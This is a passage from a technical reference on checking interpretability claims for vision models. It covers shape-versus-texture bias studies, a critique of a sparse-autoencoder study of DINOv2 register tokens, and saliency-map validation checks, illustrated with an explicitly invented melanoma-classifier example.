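Burgert and colleagues used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 or 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The coarse grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, and the fine grid also breaks up parts of the object. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original pictures:

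| Viewer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The fine shuffle did by far the most damage to the standard ResNet-50. The researchers concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. However, CNNs trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour.

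This conclusion depends on the shuffle and the filter being equally severe. The fine shuffle also creates straight edges between pieces that do not belong together, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such blocks could affect a network independently of shape. In their measurements, the shuffle left 18% of the original shape score, while the filter left 52% of the texture score. These scores are not on a common scale, so they do not establish that the two changes were equally strong.

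Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two changes on a common scale. They described every image with fixed, hand-designed features and measured how well the categories separate:

$$J=\frac{\sum_k n_k\|\mu_k-\mu\|^2}{\sum_k\sum_{i\in k}\|z_i-\mu_k\|^2},\qquad \mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

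Here *z* is the description of one image, *μ*ₖ is the average for category *k*, which has *n*ₖ images, and *μ* is the overall average. An SDI of 0.5 means the change has removed half of the measured separation.

They blurred images to weaken texture and warped them with a flexible grid to weaken shape. At similar SDI values, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping, which suggests they rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded the opposite.

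Jiang, Luo and colleagues also changed how they weakened each cue, so matching the damage may not be the main reason for the reversal. Even at one fixed setting, without matching, four of their five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after warping.

Blur also removes fine edges, which Burgert and colleagues would count partly as local shape. On Jiang, Luo and colleagues' measures, blurred images kept only 57% to 79% of their shape scores. The researchers also fitted the common scale to the same 800 images whose separation they then measured, using up to 512 dimensions, so the original images may look more separable than new photographs would.

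Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the conflict pictures and found that people often could not recognise the textures. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias formula because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20% right.

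The measured shape bias also depends on which labels the networks can choose from. When CNNs could choose from all their labels, they matched the shape in 4% of conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With a restricted set of labels, they matched the shape in 20% and the texture in 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted set, for the same networks and pictures.

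Kim and colleagues therefore built a set of 6,000 images that each show only one cue, using ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. CNNs identified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. This 17-point gap is the same as on the conflict images when CNNs could choose from all their labels, but the networks recognised both cues far more often on the new set. The shape and texture images use different categories, so part of the gap may reflect how hard those categories are to recognise.

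Geirhos and colleagues' result still describes how CNNs with standard ImageNet training classify images whose texture and shape conflict, but it does not establish that CNNs are inherently biased towards texture. Which cue they use more in ordinary photographs remains unsettled, because the answer depends on how researchers weaken each cue.

### Token roles in a sparse-autoencoder study

The claim about token roles comes from Varma and colleagues, who concluded that registers carry high-level concepts, while high-norm patch tokens carry texture and background structure. They based this on sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features that people can try to name. An autoencoder turns a token *x* into a list of features *f* and then rebuilds the token from them:

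$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training rewards an accurate copy of the token but allows only a few features to be active. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the copy.

Varma and colleagues studied layer 8 in versions of DINOv2-small with and without registers. They trained separate autoencoders on the registers, on the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, and on all the tokens of each model. To name a feature, they collected the nine patches that activated it most and used Gemma 3 to caption them. They also mapped the activations into CLIP's feature space and compared them with written concepts. Both methods linked register features with objects and high-norm features with texture.

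They then tested how much the features mattered. For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, rebuilt the tokens, and measured how far the model's representations had moved. They repeated this with the five least active features:

| Features removed | Drop in cosine similarity, five most active (%) | Drop in cosine similarity, five least active (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17 | 47.05 |
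| High-norm patch tokens | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| All tokens, model without registers | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86 | 7.39 |

Varma and colleagues concluded that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm features for keeping the model's representations stable.

#### Which tokens the study compared

The 2.37% cutoff comes from DINOv2-g, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found no distinct high-norm group at the output of DINOv2-small. In the small model, the cutoff selects about 6 of the 256 patches in a 224-pixel image, whether or not they are unusual. The study may therefore have compared registers with ordinary patch tokens that had somewhat larger norms.

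If so, the small effect in the table's second row is unsurprising, since altering a few ordinary patches should have little influence on the rest. A useful control would alter the same number of randomly chosen patch tokens. A more direct test of the claim would use DINOv2-L or DINOv2-g, which do have distinct high-norm tokens.

#### Why the least active features matter as much

The least active register features caused almost as much damage as the most active ones, possibly because the two sets overlapped. Each autoencoder allowed only six active features per token. If the researchers ranked only these six, the top five and the bottom five shared four features.

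If the bottom five instead came from the full list of features, nearly all of them would already have been zero, so removing them would have changed almost nothing. The damage would have come from replacing the register with an imperfect copy. The copies had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original tokens. Rebuilding the registers without removing any features would measure the damage from copying alone, and removing random active features would test whether the choice of features matters.

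Varma and colleagues instead infer that the registers act together as a buffer that still works after losing one register but fails after losing two. When they replaced one register with an average value, the similarity fell by only about 0.01. Replacing a second register brought the drop to about 0.50, and bright spots reappeared in the attention maps. The same five features also became the most active regardless of the image.

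They therefore conclude that the damage does not depend mainly on what the removed features mean. This weakens their broader claim. If removing almost any register features causes the same failure, the size of the damage is evidence that the model needs working registers, but not that the registers hold high-level concepts.

Parodi and colleagues' replacement tests support this narrower reading, because their classifiers did not need the registers' image-specific content. In a small DINOv3 model, even averaged registers were enough, which seems to conflict with the sudden drop in Varma and colleagues' test. But the two tests used different models and measures, and cosine similarity could fall sharply even if no information that a classifier uses is lost.

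#### What the captions describe

The feature names may also be unreliable, because a caption describes the pixels of a patch and a high-norm token may no longer represent them. If such a token forms on a patch of sky and stores information about an aircraft elsewhere in the image, the caption will still mention smooth blue sky. High-norm tokens in large models tend to form on uniform background, so this method would label them as texture whatever they contained. Registers belong to no patch, so patch captions are an even less direct guide to their content.

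The comparison with CLIP uses the activations as well as the captions, so it is more independent. But it needs ordinary tokens from similar background patches as controls. If these also matched words for texture, the result would be due to the tokens' location, not their large norms. Varma and colleagues describe another approach by Ferrando and colleagues that inserts a single feature into an image model and asks a language model to describe the effect. That would test what the feature does without relying on the patch where it was most active.

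Other experiments contradict both halves of the proposed division. High-norm tokens in DINOv2-g hold more than background texture, since a single one is usually enough to identify an aircraft model. Registers also hold simple visual information, such as the clues to an image's average colour that Drexlin and colleagues found.

The claim about token roles is therefore unsupported for true high-norm tokens. The remaining result is that disturbing several registers in DINOv2-small strongly changes its patch representations. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only one layer of the small model. They have trained autoencoders for three layers of the small, base and large models, and plan to repeat the analysis on them.

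## Checks to run before believing a map

Tests can expose most of the artifacts described so far. The eight checks below are ordered roughly from the easiest to run to the most informative. No published standard covers them all, so the selection, the pass marks and the split between minimum and extra checks are this reference's recommendations except where a source is named.

This section uses an invented example, and all its figures are made up. A hospital team has trained a large vision transformer, with 16-pixel patches and no register tokens, to label skin photographs as melanoma or benign. Some photographs include a paper ruler near the bottom. In those, the last-layer attention map is bright along the ruler and in two isolated cells on bare skin. The team wants to claim that the model treats the ruler as evidence of melanoma.

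### Record the preprocessing

The record for a map should list every step between the image file and the network, including the decoder, the library and its version, the resizing filter, antialiasing, crop, padding and pixel scaling. It should also list the exact model checkpoint and the number of register tokens. If the method needs a baseline image, the record should include its values in the network's input encoding. It also helps to save the array that entered the network and draw the map over it instead of over the original file.

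The preprocessing record passes if a second person can use it to reproduce the model's input array exactly. This check takes about an hour and prevents claims about pixels that the model never received. It can't show whether any of the preprocessing choices affected the map.

In the example, the photographs measure 1152 by 768 pixels. The software shrinks each dimension to a third and keeps the central 224 by 224 square, which discards 240 columns from each side of the original and 48 rows from both the top and the bottom. In 160 of the 800 melanoma photographs with a ruler, the ruler is entirely in the discarded area, so the team excludes those photographs. The team also learns that antialiasing was off.

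### Run the model without the content

Some parts of a map may be bright whatever the picture shows. An analyst can find them by making maps for blank images in several colours and for random noise, then averaging the maps of a few hundred ordinary pictures that lack the feature in question. Blank images revealed the traffic-light detector's blind spot, for example.

A region passes if it is brighter than the same cells in 95% of the maps made from pictures without the feature. This takes a few hundred runs of the network. The check needs both blank images and photographs, because networks can behave oddly on blank images, which are unlike their training data, and an average over photographs also reflects photographers' habits, such as centring the subject. A pattern that appears with both kinds of input probably comes from processing or architecture.

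The team's rulers lie in the bottom two rows of the 14 by 14 grid. These rows would receive 14% of the attention if the model spread it evenly. They receive 16% on blank images, 17% on photographs without rulers and 34% on photographs with rulers.

### Shift and rescale the picture

Moving the crop window by 4, 8 and 12 pixels horizontally and vertically changes where the patch boundaries fall. Including the unshifted position, this gives 16 combinations, or 48 runs per picture at three input resolutions. Each map then has to be realigned with the original picture. Comparing the total highlighting in a region is best, because a cell-by-cell comparison would penalise content that has merely crossed a patch boundary.

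Comparing the maps before realignment also helps, because patterns fixed to the grid match better then. A reasonable pass mark is for the region to keep at least 80% of its original share in every run. If it doesn't, it helps to check whether the prediction also changed, since the map may reflect a real change in the model's behaviour.

A stable map can still be wrong. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, gave consistently stable maps that located objects poorly.

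Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a formal guarantee of stability. They add random noise to the image many times and record how often each pixel ranks among the top *K*% of the map. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a pixel makes the top group in more than a share *τ* of the samples, its status in the smoothed map is guaranteed for any change to the image smaller than

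$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and *R* measures the change over all pixels together. With *σ* = 0.15 and *τ* = 0.75, *R* is about 0.1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, that is about a fifteenth of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit file. Shifting a photograph by a single pixel usually changes it far more, so the guarantee does not replace the shift test.

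In the example, the ruler rows keep between 29% and 34% of the attention after realignment. The two bright cells on bare skin move to other patches for most of the offsets.

### Change the resizing and padding

The next check is to recompute the maps with a different resizing filter or library but the same crop, so that nothing in the picture moves. If the pipeline pads its images, noise or a plain colour should replace the usual padding, as in the aeroplane experiment. Switching from a crop to a letterbox is a weaker test because it also moves and resizes the content.

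The region passes if its share again stays above 80% of the original and the prediction holds. This takes two or three extra runs per picture. A failure doesn't prove the original map was false, because a network trained with one filter may respond differently to images processed with another. The check can also miss problems that all the tested methods share, such as the loss of detail that every filter removes.

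This check matters for the hospital team because shrinking an image to a third of its width without antialiasing uses only one column in three, so the ruler's thin tick marks vanish in some photographs and keep their full contrast in others. With antialiasing, the marks appear faintly in all of them, and the ruler rows' share of attention falls from 34% to 29%. The result still passes, but the team reports the lower figure.

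### Measure token norms and attention shares

For a vision transformer, plot a histogram of the patch tokens' norms. The norms should come from the vectors that enter the layer whose attention the map shows, because norms can drop in the last layer, as they do in DINOv2-L. If the histogram has a separate group of very long vectors, mark their positions on the map. Then add up the attention that [CLS] gives to patches, to itself and to any registers.

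A region passes if its tokens belong to the ordinary group. No cutoff for attention share is safe, because a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute little. If a large share of the attention goes to tokens outside the patch grid, the next check is to compare the output based on patches alone with the full output. All these numbers come from one run per image. They aren't enough to determine whether an ordinary token still describes its own patch after many layers of attention.

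In the example, most norms lie between 30 and 70, with a separate group above 300. The two cells on bare skin are in that group and the ruler cells are not, so the team stops treating the two cells as evidence about the skin beneath them.

### Randomise the weights and show the real grid

The weight-randomisation test needs only one new map per picture. A map passes if it changes clearly on at least two similarity measures. Passing shows only that the map depends on the weights. The team's maps pass, with a rank correlation of 0.06 between the maps made before and after randomisation.

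The published figure should include the map at its native resolution, with each cell drawn as a plain square and the actual values beside the colour scale, so that readers don't mistake interpolation for detail. The claim passes if every feature it refers to is at least as large as a cell. Each cell in the team's map covers 48 by 48 pixels of the original photograph, so the map cannot separate the tick marks from the printed numbers or the skin beside them.

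### Remove the region and measure the effect

The checks so far test whether a pattern is an artifact. To find out whether a region affects the output, researchers have to change the region. They can remove it and measure how much the score drops, but the pixels that replace it are also content, because a network has no input that means "nothing here".

#### Deletion and insertion scores

A deletion score tests a whole map. The software replaces pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and averages the model's probability for the class along the way. If the map is good, the probability should fall early, so low scores are better. For an insertion score, the software starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so high scores are better.

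Let *T*_q be the top-ranked fraction *q* of the pixels and *B*_q the bottom-ranked fraction. If *p* is the probability of the class, *x*∖*A* is the image with the pixels in *A* replaced, and *Q* is the list of fractions tested, the two scores are

$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(x\setminus T_q),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}p(x\setminus B_q)$$

For example, if the probability during deletion goes from 0.90 to 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, the deletion score is 0.30. Muzellec and colleagues judged filtered gradients by a faithfulness score, which is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

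The two scores can rank the same methods very differently. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, report these averages for ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Raw gradient | 0.257 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Maps optimised for insertion | 0.849 | 0.207 |

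Integrated gradients had the best deletion score and the worst insertion score in their comparison. A likely reason is that its highest-ranked pixels are scattered, which keeps the network's confidence low in both tests.

Zhang and McMillan created the maps in the last row to show that a high insertion score can mislead. Given an all-black image and a class to explain, the same optimiser produced patterns that made CNNs predict that class in 92.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. For a small vision transformer, the figure was 99.5%. The optimiser could therefore produce patterns that trigger a class even when the image contained no evidence for it.

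They also switched off the internal channels that had supported ResNet-50's original prediction. The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score, compared with 38% to 46% for the other methods they report. They recommend combining insertion scores with a check like this.

That advice applies to newer methods that train directly on the score. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a network to produce maps with high insertion scores. Such maps will do well on insertion, so stronger evidence for them must come from other tests. The researchers report good results on several, including weight randomisation.

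#### The choice of fill

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 saliency methods, using 11 fills for the deleted pixels, such as black, the average colour and random noise. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill.

The choice of fill can change which attribution method looks better, even in a linear model. Suppose the score is 3*a* + *b*, and pixels *a* and *b* have values 0.1 and 0.9. Turning them black lowers the score by 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so *b* matters more, which agrees with gradient-times-input. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by 1.5 and 0.5, so *a* matters more, which agrees with the raw gradient. Blackening measures how much each pixel contributes to the score, while adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, so each fill favours the method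 that measures the same thing.

Insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network processed as unlike its training data. With most fills, the network also predicted some class confidently even when the fill covered the entire image.

A realistic fill from an image generator can put back the feature that was removed. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator will replace removed snow with more snow, and the score will barely change. Picard and colleagues instead use a fill image constructed for each network to produce zero activity just before its final layer. By their measures, it removes more information than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data.

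Researchers have not settled on one fill. Møller and colleagues follow a common convention, using black for deletion and blur for insertion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages results over black, the mean colour and blur. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's mean colour for both scores. It also states the number of steps, the tie-breaking rule and the software version it matched, which makes its results possible to reproduce. Because the fills differ, scores from these papers are not directly comparable.

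#### Missingness bias

A network can classify blacked-out squares as an object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs by turning them black. As more patches disappeared, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

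The bias affects both the maps and the tests of the maps. LIME, a method that scores image regions by switching them on and off, produced explanations for ResNet-50 that changed with the colour used to fill the switched-off regions. Across eight colours, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

The researchers then blacked out the highest-ranked regions and counted how often the prediction changed. They compared ResNet-50's own LIME maps with maps from a second ResNet-50, maps from a vision transformer and random maps. Predictions changed at about the same rate for all four, so the test could not distinguish a real explanation from a random one.

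Removing regions in both orders of importance partly corrects for the bias that blank regions introduce. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) sets a transformer's 196 patches to zero one at a time, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and subtracts one run's average score from the other's. Because both runs have the same number of blank patches at each step, the subtraction cancels part of the bias. It can't cancel effects that depend on how the blank patches are arranged, such as whether they form one block or many scattered holes.

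#### Dropping tokens in a vision transformer

A plain vision transformer can process any subset of its tokens, so a cleaner option is to delete the tokens for the unwanted region. The software does this after adding the position embeddings but before the first layer, where tokens start to exchange information.

Jain and colleagues tried this on a small ViT. The model often kept its prediction even after losing large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. The test of LIME maps also worked again. The model's own maps changed its predictions fastest, followed by maps from an identical network with a different random start. Random maps and maps from ResNet-50 had little effect.

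Token dropping has limits too. It can remove only whole patches, and it does not work directly with networks such as Swin that need a complete grid. The missing position codes still reveal the shape of the removed region. In models with high-norm tokens, another patch may take over a deleted token's role, so a small drop in the score does not prove that the token was unimportant.

#### Retraining after removal

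Another solution is to train a network on the altered images, so that the replaced pixels are familiar to it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced this approach, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They rank the pixels of every training and test image with a saliency method, replace the highest-ranked share with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch. The better the method is at finding useful pixels, the lower the new network's accuracy should be.

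A control experiment shows why unfamiliar images are a problem. ResNet-50 classified intact ImageNet pictures with 76.68% accuracy. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but a network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Much of the information therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

Raw gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random choice of pixels on ROAR, and often did worse. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random. The comparison took a lot of computation because the researchers made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 networks in total.

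ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the maps, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a classifier recognises cartons by a watermark and the map correctly highlights it. A new network trained on images without the watermark can learn to recognise the carton itself. Accuracy then barely falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. ROAR therefore measures how much of the dataset's useful information a map covers, which may differ from what the original model used.

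A second criticism is that ROAR rewards blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random parts of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. With half of each picture gone, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a rectangle. Neither pattern contains any information about a model, but by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation.

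They then blurred real saliency maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant designed to correct another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the removed area reveals the class. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its maps improved their ROAR results.

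This bias may explain part of VarGrad's success, since Hooker and colleagues observed that the two best methods tended to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues still consider ROAR useful but recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score.

Jain and colleagues used a form of retraining that takes less compute. They trained ResNet-50 once with a random half of the patches blacked out, and the test could then again distinguish the network's LIME maps from random ones. One retrained network can be used to test many maps, though it is still not the original model.

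#### Testing the region named in the claim

Most papers make a claim about one region, so they don't need a score for the whole map. The recommended test replaces that region with at least two different fills and, in a plain ViT, also drops its tokens. It then makes the same changes to about 20 control regions of the same size and shape, at a similar distance from the border, to measure the damage that any hole of that shape would cause.

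The claim passes if the score moves in the same direction with every method and by more than it does for 95% of the controls. Adding the feature to pictures that lack it is a valuable second test, because if two cues are interchangeable, removing one may change nothing, while adding one to a picture with neither can still change the score. Even a clear result doesn't show which property of the region matters.

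The team applies four methods to the ruler and 20 control regions in each of the 640 photographs, which takes 53,760 runs of the network, or a few minutes on a modern graphics processor. The average melanoma probability starts at 0.81:

| Change (invented figures) | Drop for ruler | Average drop for controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Blur | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Skin copied from the same photograph | 0.12 | 0.01 |
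| Tokens dropped | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Pasting a ruler onto benign photographs raises their average predicted probability of melanoma from 0.14 to 0.22, while pasting a plain grey strip raises it only to 0.15. Covering the lesion in melanoma photographs lowers the probability from 0.81 to 0.23. The model therefore does use the ruler as evidence of melanoma, but the lesion has a much larger effect. The attention map could not have shown either effect because it is not specific to a class.

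### What to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist that is the closest thing to an existing standard. Three items define the question by specifying the model and the exact output that the map explains, the unit that receives a score (such as a pixel or a patch) along with any smoothing or rescaling of the display, and the baseline. Four describe the method, including its mathematical guarantees, number of samples and random seeds. The last three are a randomisation test, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply.

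The checklist would catch many problems with baselines and display. It does not explicitly include the resizing filter, crop, padding or number of registers, so a paper could satisfy every item and still omit the cause of an artifact. The record described above covers these details.

The same survey recommends that biomedical studies report results from several saliency methods side by side and involve domain experts in the evaluation. It also describes a test from language research in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the map highlights it. The test is useful because researchers rarely know in advance what a map should highlight.

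The following division is this reference's own recommendation:

| Check | Any paper that interprets a map | Added for medical or safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Full record | Results for every device and pipeline in use |
| Blank and average maps | Blank, noise and at least 200 ordinary pictures | Separate averages for each site |
| Shifts and resolutions | Four offsets | Sixteen offsets at three resolutions |
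| Resizing and padding | One alternative | Every alternative in use |
| Norms and attention shares | Transformers only | Comparison with patch-only output |
| Random weights | All weights, two similarity measures | Several random seeds |
| Native resolution | One example in the paper | Every map shown to users |
| Intervention | Two fills with matched controls | Separately trained models, a planted shortcut and new pictures |

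The hospital team is making a medical claim, so it also needs the checks in the right-hand column. It trains four more copies of the model, and the ruler raises the melanoma score in all of them. It then photographs 60 new lesions, once with a ruler and once without, which avoids the problem of artificial fills because both pictures are real. The ruler raises the average melanoma probability by 0.07, somewhat less than in the edited pictures, and the team reports that figure as its main result.
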